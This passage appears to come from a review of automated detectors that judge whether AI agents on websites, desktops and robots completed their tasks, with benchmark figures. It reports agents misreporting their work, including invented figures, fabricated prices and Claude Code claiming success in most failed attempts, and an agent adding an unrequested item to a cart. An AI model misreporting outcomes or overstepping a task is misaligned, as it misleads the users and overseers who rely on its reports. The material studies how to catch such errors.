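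The prompt for the final step contains strict rules. If the user asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the attempt fails, even though everything on the page costs less than $50. If the task uses a word like "cheapest", the agent normally has to use the site's sort function. These rules suit a benchmark with many tasks about filters and sorting, but a real user might be happy with some of the results that fail under them.

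WebJudge calls a large model once per screenshot, plus once to extract the key points and once to give the verdict. To reduce these calls, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to describe and score the screenshots, using examples from larger models. Each attempt then takes only two calls to the large model, regardless of length. Average agreement with people was slightly higher, at 87.0%.

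### The Universal Verifier

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single relevance score for the whole task. The detector that Rosset and colleagues call the Universal Verifier gives it a separate score for every requirement, so evidence about a minor requirement is less likely to get lost. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a maximum number of points for each, from the task alone. In early versions, one call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
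2. The model scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For T + 1 screenshots and N criteria, the result is a relevance matrix with T + 1 rows and N columns.
4. For each criterion, the program selects the k screenshots with the highest ratings. Later screenshots win ties, since they show the more recent state.
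5. The model extracts the evidence about each criterion from its selected screenshots, and checks whether the rubric's assumptions held on the actual site.
6. It scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots decide.
7. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
8. A further call gives the outcome verdict, success or failure.
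9. A last step classifies the errors and locates each one in the trajectory.

Scoring an attempt twice, once with the screenshots and once without, helps to expose invented claims. A model that sees the screenshots may itself supply evidence for a claim that the agent made without any. If the two scores differ, the claim needs a closer look. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%, a discrepancy that many human reviewers would miss.

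The Universal Verifier also reverses WebVoyager's rule about claims that no screenshot supports. If the agent reports a price that appears nowhere in the record, the verifier treats it as a fabrication and fails the attempt. It also fails an attempt that skips necessary evidence, for example by naming the top ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. The agent may still report that something doesn't exist if none of the pages show it and there is no general reason to expect it.

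Step 7 is necessary because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to compare delivery times for a car part at two shops. It did so but also put the part in the shopping cart. No sensible rubric for that task would include "does not add the part to the cart".

The Universal Verifier takes a lot of computing and design work. It needed 65 model calls to judge an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though many can run in parallel. WebJudge without its fine-tuned model would need 49. The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one expert refined over 32 experiments in three weeks. It agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. But the prompts contain much of its definition of success, so someone with different standards would have to rewrite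 them.

### Process scores and outcome labels

The rubric produces the process score:

r = Σ earned points / Σ maximum points

Both sums include only the criteria that apply to the attempt. For example, if the task is to report the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no direct flight, neither sum includes the price criterion.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development. One common fault was the phantom criterion, a requirement that the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 with these three phantom criteria and 5 out of 6 (0.83) without them, which is above the paper's 0.8 threshold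 for a good process.

Another fault was the cascading error, where an agent loses points under several criteria for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The agent should lose points once for that mistake, but get full points for looking up the net worth if it reports Timberlake's correctly. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong number.

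The agent loses points on the process score for failures it could control, such as choosing the wrong product, ignoring a filter it needed, or giving up after one failed attempt. It doesn't lose points for failures outside its control, such as those caused by a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors), a login page for which it has no password, or a sold-out product.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a blue kettle from a particular shop. The rubric gives 4 points for finding the right model, 2 for choosing blue and 4 for placing the order. The agent finds the kettle and chooses blue, but the shop requires an account at checkout. The agent has no login details, so it stops and tells the user why. It gets all 10 points, including the 4 for the order, because it did everything it could. Its process score is 1.0, but the outcome is a failure because the order wasn't placed.

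If the agent had met the same login page and reported that the order had gone through, it would lose the 4 points for the order and score 0.6. If there were no login page and the agent ordered a white kettle, it would score 0.8, which meets the threshold even though the user gets the wrong kettle. A weighted sum can't reliably show whether one mistake ruined the result, which is a good reason to judge the outcome separately.

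The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, or booking a restaurant table through a different website, unless the instruction made the website essential. These decisions require judgement, but judging the process is even harder, and human raters agreed about it less often than about the outcome.

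### Training a detector for software tasks

A training run may need verdicts on many thousands of attempts, and calling a large commercial model for each gets expensive. One solution is to have the large model label a set of attempts, then train a smaller model to reproduce its verdicts. *OpenWebRL* (2026) does this with 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. The resulting 8-billion-parameter detector reads the instruction, the final answer, recent screenshots and the history of actions, then outputs a written explanation and a verdict. It is much cheaper to run, but it probably also learns GPT-4.1's mistakes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a few attempts labelled by people and expand them into 10,000 training examples. Each verdict then involves four components, which condense the record, ground the judgement, search for evidence and analyse it. The last two run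 in a loop.

Other detectors learn from existing datasets. Song and colleagues combined about 30,000 mostly successful recordings of people and agents with 23,000 attempts by 30 agents on OSWorld, whose scripts labeled the attempts. Only 32% of the OSWorld attempts succeeded, so they provided many real failures. For the other recordings, Song and colleagues created failures much as Lee and colleagues did for robots. A VLM looked at a successful recording and wrote a different instruction that would have been plausible on the same screens. It also marked the step where the recording clearly stopped matching the new instruction.

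A recording paired with the wrong instruction shows a competent attempt at a different task. Real failures are more often clumsy or incomplete attempts at the right task, so the OSWorld data may be more useful for learning to recognize them.

The ExeVRM detector takes the instruction and one screenshot per step. It doesn't use the action log or the agent's reasoning, so it can judge any agent whose screenshots are recorded. It outputs whether the attempt succeeded and, if not, where it first went wrong. To fit long recordings into the model at high resolution, it discards large uniform areas of each screenshot, along with any patch that closely resembles the last version kept from the same position. This removes toolbars and backgrounds with little computation, but a single changed digit might be too small a difference to be kept. The 8-billion-parameter version judged 84.7% of test attempts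 correctly, compared with 75.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

In *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the agent and the detector are the same model. For tasks with no program or reference answer to check against, the model reads the full text history and the last five screenshots, then outputs a score. Its developers trained it to judge with extra labelled data and reinforcement learning on single verdicts. This avoids building a second model, but if the model misreads a page while doing a task, it may well repeat the error when it scores the result.

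In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL to read the whole trajectory and judge both the overall result and each action, marking the actions that led to failure or repeated earlier work. Training the model to also describe how the screen changed made its verdicts more accurate. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) also combines a judgement of the whole attempt with one for each action, but checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) scores steps against a checklist, with "yes", "no" and "in progress" as the options. These step scores differ from Rosset and colleagues' process score, which grades a finished attempt and can use later screenshots to correct an earlier impression.

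Rubrics have since become part of model-based rewards too. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), the detector takes the instruction, a selection from the trajectory, and task-specific success criteria, and outputs 1 or 0. As in the Universal Verifier, the criteria must be set before the verdict, so a bad criterion can still cause a wrong verdict even when the detector reads the screen correctly.

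## What if the recording does not show whether the task succeeded?

The detectors described so far are passive, meaning they judge only the recording. This fails when the outcome depends on hidden state, which is anything in the environment that decides success but doesn't appear in the recording. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu, a desktop operating system. The agent opened the menu and clicked at the switch, and the menu closed before the next screenshot. The final screenshot shows an ordinary desktop, which would look the same whether or not the click had worked. The agent claimed success, but the switch was still off.

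This problem is common when the task produces a saved file, such as an image exported from a presentation, because the file is outside the application window. A settings page can display the right option without showing whether the program saved it. If every slide needs speaker notes, the slide missing them may never have appeared on screen. In *ProRe*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent told to take two photos, where even people can't tell from the screenshots whether it did.

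Hidden state can also make a success look like a failure. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent*, an agent updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old numbers. A passive detector marked the attempt as a failure because of the outdated screenshot.

### Why a better model doesn't help

If two attempts have the same goal and the same recording, a passive detector must give them the same verdict, even if one succeeded and the other failed. If a fraction q of the attempts with that goal and recording succeeded, no passive detector can judge more than a fraction max(q, 1 − q) of them correctly.

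Suppose 100 attempts at the Do Not Disturb task all end with that ordinary desktop, and the click worked in 60 of them. The most accurate rule is to pass all 100, which gives 60% accuracy and 40 false positives. A calibrated detector would output 0.6 for each attempt, but no threshold on that score would separate the 60 successes from the 40 failures. Identical recordings are rare, but the same limit applies if the recordings differ only in ways unrelated to the outcome, such as the time on the clock.

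How much this matters depends on the tasks. The benchmark in *Interactive Reward Agent* has 321 recorded attempts at desktop tasks. Only 40 are of a type where the visible interface usually shows whether the task succeeded. For another 89, success depends on settings and similar hidden state, and for the other 192 it depends on the contents of output files. The best of four passive detectors still judged 78.8% of the attempts correctly, so screenshots often contain good indirect evidence.

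*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that reads screenshots with programs that read the application's state. The programs agreed with people on 113 of 120 attempts, and the model agreed with them on 95. Some of the mistakes the model missed were tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The comparison favours programs, though, because it left out tasks that need visual judgement, such as checking whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

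An agent can wrongly report success even when the recording shows that it failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tests AI agents that control robots, and Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming that the task was complete. A check that used only the final camera frames Claude Code had already received caught 70.2% of these false claims, so gathering more evidence might not have helped in those cases.

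### Inspecting the environment afterwards

An interactive detector takes over the computer once the agent has stopped and looks for the missing evidence. In Dai and colleagues' system, a general model turns the original task into a probing task, which a second agent carries out. For "take two photos", the probing task is to find newly taken photos in the gallery.

Probing is usually easier than doing the task because the agent mostly just has to reach the right page. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, one agent completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. But a third of the probes failed, and a detector that treats "I couldn't find the photos" as "there are no photos" will reject real successes.

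VAGEN, the detector from Cui and colleagues, inspects the computer only if cheaper evidence runs out:

1. It judges from the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. A separate model writes the summary and omits the agent's plans, which often contain mistakes.
2. If that isn't enough, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If the outcome is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or clicks through the interface as the agent did.

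VAGEN stops as soon as it has enough evidence, and gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. In the Do Not Disturb case, the old screenshots didn't show whether the task had succeeded. VAGEN then saw a notification on the live desktop, opened the menu and found the switch off.

Cui and colleagues tested it on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. They used attempts by a strong agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a weak one (UI-TARS-1.5-7B), and ran every detector on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels.

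| Detector | Strong agent's attempts | Weak agent's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive detector | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Dai and colleagues' detector | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| VAGEN | 92.9 | 93.4 |

VAGEN's agreement with the benchmark's own scripts was much lower, at 83.1% and 85.0%, mainly because the scripts reject some valid solutions. One agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names.

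VAGEN's agreement with the scripts fell by about five points when it had no tools for inspecting the computer, and by about one point when it lacked only the shell and Python, so most of the benefit came from clicking through the interface. Cui and colleagues also used VAGEN's verdicts as rewards to train the weak agent, whose success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. It rose to 30.5% when the rewards came from the detector by Dai and colleagues.

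### VeriCUA: learning what to check and when to stop

VAGEN uses a general model that follows written instructions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriCUA* that a detector has to learn from practice which checks are worth making. The task description shows what a sensible check would be, but not where the evidence is or whether the detector can reach it.

The main example is the task that requires notes on every slide. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the detector, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the inspection scrolled on without reaching a verdict. The trained detector looked for one slide without notes, which would prove that the task had failed, so it could stop as soon as it found one. To confirm a success, a detector still has to account for every slide.

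VeriCUA has two parts, a Judge that decides what to check and a Probe that operates the computer. They work in a loop:

1. The Judge reads the task, the log of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If all the checks are satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure. Otherwise the Judge answers "uncertain".
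3. After an "uncertain", the Probe receives the unresolved checks and inspects the live machine for up to 15 steps.
4. The Probe returns a new status for the checks it could settle, with screenshots as evidence. The Judge keeps the wording of its checks, updates their status and decides again.

The Probe can run at most twice. It is frozen, so training changes only the Judge, and any improvement must come from better checks and better decisions about when to stop. Freezing the Probe also lets users swap it for another. One with 4 billion parameters worked as well as the original with 35 billion.

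The wording of a check makes a large difference. In one task, the agent had to disable a feature called Presenter Console. When the check named only the feature, the Probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. VeriCUA's check also named the menu where the setting is, and the Probe confirmed it in two steps.

The Judge's instructions forbid it from treating words like "saved" or "done" in the action log as evidence. They also tell it to accept the Probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, so if the Probe misreads a page, the Judge can easily repeat the error in its verdict.

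#### One verification per end state

Training the Judge is harder than training an agent. Engineers can reset an agent's starting state, run the same task several times and reward the attempts that did better than the rest. The Judge starts from whatever state the agent left behind. That state may include unsaved edits or open dialogs, so running the agent again may not reproduce it. The first inspection may also change it. Wang and colleagues therefore get only one verification from each end state, and can't compare it with a second to tell whether the Probe was needed.

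They put that information into the reward instead:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The table implies a rule for when to probe. Let p be the chance that a verdict based on the recording alone is correct, and p′ the chance after probing. Leaving aside unresolved verdicts, the expected rewards are:

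- Without the Probe: 1.0p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
- With the Probe: 0.7p′ − 0.3(1 − p′) = p′ − 0.3

Probing raises the expected reward if p′ > 1.7p − 0.4, where p and p′ are the Judge's chances of being right without and with the probe. If the recording leaves the Judge at 50%, probing is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because mistakes are penalised less after a probe. Above about 82%, even a perfect probe isn't worthwhile, so a Judge that maximises this reward will accept up to about an 18% chance of error without probing. That may be fine for a training run with thousands of verdicts, but it seems too lax for checking one important task. The reward also penalises false positives and false negatives equally.

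With no second verification to compare against, Wang and colleagues compare each reward with the others in the same batch, which come from different tasks and end states:

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here r is the reward for one verification, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four verifications receive rewards of 1.0, 0.7, −0.3 and −1.0, the mean is 0.1 and the values of A are about 1.13, 0.75, −0.50 and −1.38. Training makes everything the Judge wrote in the first two verifications more likely, and everything in the other two less likely. The signal is noisy because a well-chosen check on a difficult end state can receive a lower reward than a careless check on an easy one. Over many batches the noise should average out.

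Before reinforcement learning, the Judge learned to imitate about 1,270 verifications by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, all of which had reached the correct verdict. On OSWorld, imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement with the benchmark's scripts from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.00%. Imitation therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain.

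#### How well it works, and where

Wang and colleagues trained the Judge only on OSWorld, then tested it on 414 recorded attempts from OSWorld, 100 from MobileWorld (phone tasks) and 100 from WebArena-Verified (a revised version of WebArena). The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the executable checks. All the Judges used the same Probe within each benchmark, and the last column is the average of the three benchmarks, weighted equally.

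| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, prompted | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy for checking matters more than the size of the model. The averages support this, since the prompted models all score between 68% and 70%. The results for separate groups of tasks support it less clearly. On OSWorld, prompted GPT-5.4 beat the prompted 4B model by eight points and nearly tied with the trained one. On the phone tasks, it scored lower than both smaller Judges.

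Training raised the 4B Judge's accuracy by 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and only 1.25 on WebArena-Verified. That last gain is about one extra correct verdict in 100 web attempts, which is little evidence that what the Judge learned carries over to websites. Its 62.75% accuracy on web tasks is also too low to make individual verdicts trustworthy.

In the same test, the untrained 4B model reached 65.34% on OSWorld using VAGEN's procedure. Cui and colleagues' much higher figures came from a stronger model and different attempts, and the highest came from human labels. VAGEN's staged instructions probably require a capable model.

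Without the Probe, the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld fell from 82.00% to 74.09%. Some of that drop may come from "uncertain" answers, which can't match a label of success or failure. Most of the benefit came from the first round of probing.

Wang and colleagues then used the verdicts to train an agent on 206 tasks that each involve a single application. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The share solved rose from 43.93% to 47.14% over all 280 test tasks, and from 17.57% to 22.97% on the 74 tasks that involve several applications, none of which the agent had trained on.

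These gains from the trained Judge's rewards amount to nine more tasks completed overall and four more among tasks that use several applications. Rewards from the untrained Judge led to five more overall and two more among tasks that use several applications. The differences between the two Judges are small enough that another training run might change them.

The trained Judge also used the Probe less often while the agent was training, in 4.28% of verifications compared with 5.70% for the untrained Judge. Its verdicts agreed with the scripts more often (81.4% against 77.8%), and it wrongly rejected fewer successes. Since it rarely checked the live machine, much of the improvement in this run probably came from judging the recordings better.

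### What probing costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. *Interactive Reward Agent* describes a detector that writes a list of conditions and checks each one with tools. With GPT-5.5, the detector was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% when the same model judged from the first and last screenshots. The screenshot verdict took about 3,000 tokens. The interactive one took a median of 14,900, and a few very long inspections raised the mean to 59,500. VeriCUA needed 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 prompted with examples, though that count excludes the tokens the Judges used.

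Access to the machine can make verdicts worse. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, the smaller model Qwen3.6 recognised far fewer successes when it explored the interface without a list of conditions than when it judged from screenshots. It apparently treated its own failure to find evidence as proof that the task had failed. With the list and better tools, it did better than with screenshots alone.

Probes can also alter what they inspect. A detector that opens a document may trigger a save, and one that clicks through settings may change them. *Interactive Reward Agent* ran its reference scripts after the detector had finished. The runs with passive detectors contained 171 successes and those with interactive detectors contained 152 to 164, although the recorded actions were the same. Imperfect replays may explain part of the difference, but some inspections probably spoiled a completed task.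 If the detector then reported a failure, the test counted that report as correct. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by recording the outcome before the Probe starts.

The usual protection is to restrict the detector to reading. VeriCUA's Probe has instructions not to save or delete anything, and on websites not to send, submit or buy anything. A model can break these instructions, so Cui and colleagues recommend running such detectors in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

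A detector can check some outcomes by reading, such as opening the order page to see whether a purchase went through. Other checks may require it to act. To find out whether a new email rule works, it might have to send a message, and it can't test a "delete account" button without risking the account. For these tasks, some of the state stays hidden, and its verdict is again a guess from indirect evidence.

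Someone can probe the end state of an old recording only if the machine also still exists or can be recreated. To test VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues replayed each attempt six times and kept only those with the same outcome every time. Attempts that depend on changing web content or unsaved work are more likely to be excluded, so the published accuracy may overstate how well VeriCUA judges them.

### Can a robot look again, or touch?

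Robots have equivalents of probing, some much older than VLMs. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a robot that picked parts out of bins. After lifting its gripper out of the bin, the robot tried to close the gripper again. If the fingers didn't close fully, they were holding something. With a finer gripper, the robot held the tips in front of a red table tennis racket and measured how much red appeared in the camera image.

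A robot can also move its camera for a better view. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a VLM checks the result of each action by answering several versions of the same question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" If the answers disagree, or the VLM reports that the view is insufficient, it suggests a direction such as "left" or "closer". The robot moves that way and the VLM checks again. The system completed 88% of 100 real household tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two other systems. That comparison covers the whole system, including how it replans after a failure, so it doesn't show how much the extra views helped.

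Touch may be more useful than another picture when a plug stops just short of its socket. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra force and touch readings as well as camera images while it controlled a robot arm. They tested it on 15 types of connector, and it fully inserted the connector in 136 of 150 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the connector reached its mechanical limit, however it looked on camera. Force readings also need interpretation, because pushing against the socket's rim produces a high force too. The same model inserts the connector and decides when it is finished, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of a separate detector.

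*High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) mentions a possible extra test in which the robot pushes, pulls and again pushes the cable after inserting the plug. This is the closest match to a person tugging at the peg, but pulling too hard could undo the insertion, much as a careless click can undo a setting. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists collisions, delays and irreversible actions among the drawbacks of acting to gather evidence. A robot that knocks over a glass while looking for a better view can't return to an earlier state by restoring a snapshot.

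## How accurate are robot detectors, and does it hold on new robots and scenes?

Papers that introduce a robot detector often report accuracies above 80% or 90%, but the test attempts usually come from the same robots, cameras and laboratories as the training attempts. Someone who wants to use the detector on another robot needs to know how accurate it is under distribution shift, when the attempts it judges differ from the data it was trained on.

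Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to measure this. They took 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation, and used the outcome labels that came with them. Three-quarters of the 1,176 failures happened by accident. In most of the others, a person staged the mistake or edited a successful recording. Every source shows arms with two-fingered grippers working at a table, so FailBench provides no evidence about humanoids or mobile robots.

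The 13 detectors tested were six general VLMs, two models trained for robot work in general, and five models fine-tuned to judge robot attempts. The main score is balanced accuracy averaged over 13 of the 14 sources, with each source counting equally. The remaining source contains only failures, so it has no balanced accuracy.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75. Pooling all attempts reverses their order, with Gemini at 0.74 and Gemma at 0.76, so neither is clearly better. GPT-4o scored 0.69, and the five fine-tuned detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The table shows eight of the sources.

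| Source | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC (staged grasping and positioning errors) | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL (moving items between bins) | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoboReward (mixed robots) | 100 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| UR5-Fail (picking, placing, pushing) | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| RoboArena (tasks chosen by evaluators) | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
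| ArmnetBench (low-cost arms) | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T (many skills, seven set-ups) | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly with tight fits) | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores range from 0.60 to 0.90 across data sources, so its average is a poor guide to how well it will do on any particular robot. The scores for single sources are also noisy. With 60 attempts, a score of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.08. When Navasardyan and colleagues reran Gemini on the RH20T recordings with settings that made its output less random, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.655.

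The detectors scored only about 1.3 points higher on average on the two simulated sources than on the real ones, and they ranked in almost the same order in both settings.

FailBench is probably a little easier than ordinary use because Navasardyan and colleagues left out borderline attempts, such as those that ArmnetBench grades as "suboptimal". They also inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. But FailBench has no human score for comparison, and even a perfect viewer might not reach 1.0, because some labels came from an operator standing next to the robot who could see things the cameras missed.

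### Does training on robot failures help?

Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each of the five fine-tuned detectors with the general model it started from, using the same prompt and settings.

| Fine-tuned detector | Base model | Fine-tuned | Base | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 | −0.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 | −5.7 |
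| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 | −8.8 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 | −4.0 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 | −0.3 |

All five score lower than their base models, but two of the gaps are under half a point, which is too small to be meaningful. FailSense's base model was already close to chance, so its score had little room to fall. The three larger drops are better evidence that fine-tuning on one collection of failures can make a model worse at judging others.

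Guardian nearly ties its base model overall because it does better on two of FailBench's sources and worse on the other eleven combined. Guardian's developers also created those two sources, where it beats the base model by 16 and 29 points. On the other eleven it scores 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the base model. The 29-point gain is on a source whose failures are edited recordings of successes. It may come from Guardian having learned to recognise traces of the editing, or just from its familiarity with that robot and its surroundings.

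A detector doesn't always score higher than its base model, even on data from its own developers. RoboReward-8B and its base model both score 0.71 on attempts from RoboReward's benchmark. RoboFAC-7B scores 0.53 on recordings from its own project, while its base model scores 0.68.

RoboFAC-7B's 0.53 looks odd next to the 80.6% accuracy that its developers published, but most of the difference comes from the mix of successes and failures. The published test set has 960 failures and 244 successes, so a detector that always answers "failure" would score 960/1,204, or 79.7%. FailBench has 30 of each from the same source. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures, but it also rejected 28 of the 30 successes. Applying these rates to the published mix gives

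(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 ≈ 0.811

which is within half a point of the published figure. The balanced accuracy for the same behaviour is ½ × (30/30 + 2/30) ≈ 0.53. The published score was therefore never good evidence that the detector could recognise a success. The ViFailback test set has the same problem: 445 of its 500 attempts are failures, so always answering "failure" would score 89%.

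The gap for *I-FailSense* probably has a different cause. The paper reports 90% accuracy on simulated attempts in which the robot's behaviour didn't match the instruction. FailSense-Calvin-3B, a detector from the same project, scores 0.50 on FailBench, where most failures are attempts at the right task that went wrong. Its best FailBench score, 0.64, is on a source where half the failures involve the wrong object, which is closer to what it was trained for.

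### Visible motion and contact

The assembly recordings in REASSEMBLE were the hardest of the real sources. In them, a person remotely controls a robot arm that fits parts into a standard test board and removes them. No detector scored above 0.60 on these attempts in the main test, and the average was 0.52. With only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about nine points, so the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run, which still means it was wrong about two times in five.

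Navasardyan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of evidence each task requires. Detectors do well when success can be judged from which object moved and where it went, but they perform close to chance when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated. The low assembly score fits this explanation, but they did not label the attempts by type of evidence, so they could not measure the difference directly. They also suggest that the detectors may lack knowledge of this particular board or struggle with small parts.

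The rest of the explanation comes from reading through errors by hand, mostly Gemma's, because its reasoning is visible. Navasardyan and colleagues had no fixed procedure for this, looked at a small share of the errors, and say that none of these observations is statistically supported. Their impressions were:

- Gemma usually notices when the robot handles the wrong object or one of the wrong colour. It often misses a slipping grasp, a gripper that closes on nothing, or an object released in the wrong place.
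- It often identifies the uncertain detail and then answers "success" anyway. In one case, it asked itself whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at the opening, and never settled the question.
- It sometimes reports things that aren't there. In one recording the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside it.
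- It doesn't reconcile camera views. Some grapes looked as if the gripper was holding them from one angle, while two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma passed the attempt.

Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one, so its mistakes don't come from reasoning too little on hard attempts. But hard attempts may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so these averages don't show whether a higher reasoning budget would help.

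The direction of a detector's errors is hard to predict. The paper's abstract calls the tendency to answer "success" in unclear cases a systematic bias. That may be true of Gemma, but other detectors err in the opposite direction. RoboFAC-7B rejects almost everything. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a VLM judge that was tested on 100 real RoboArena clips, half of them successes, and agreed with human labels on 78. It passed only 10% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes.

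Better images may not be enough for contact tasks. Shan and colleagues argue that cameras alone are unreliable for judging contact because views get blocked and visual precision is limited. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), robots with touch sensors and no wrist camera inserted a plug in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for robots with a wrist camera and no touch sensors. For wiping a whiteboard, the figures were 71.7% and 46.7%. These results are about controlling a robot, and a detector might benefit less from touch. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues didn't use, so researchers could test whether such recordings help detectors using existing data.

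### Cropping the picture and taking a vote

The area that shows whether the robot succeeded may cover only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a cropping step before the detector gives its verdict. A model is given the instruction and four frames from the attempt, and draws a rectangle around the area that should show the outcome. The program crops the video from fixed cameras to that rectangle, and the detector judges the cropped video with its usual prompt.

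With Gemini 3 Flash doing both jobs, cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63. About half of the net gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where the score rose by nearly 11 points. Scores fell on three other two-class sources, including by 4.5 points on PhAIL. A crop could easily remove evidence the detector needs, such as the destination bin.

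Removing distractions seems to help more than magnification. With Gemma as the detector and Gemini drawing the rectangles, cropping raised the average from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well, at 0.784, while enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave only 0.774. On the assembly tasks, cropping improved Gemini from 0.567 to 0.591. Cropping would likely have helped more if the detector had only been overlooking visible evidence, so some of the evidence probably isn't in the pictures.

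Voting helped even less. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors cost about three times as much as the best one alone and scored 0.78, compared with 0.76. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

The strongest detectors share too many errors to favour a majority vote, even though different models often make different mistakes. For an average pair of detectors, both were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. If three detectors with accuracies of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.69 made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, and all three would be wrong on about 40 of FailBench's attempts. In practice, the top three were all wrong on 134 attempts.

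### Why RoboJev scores 95% on one robot and 78% elsewhere

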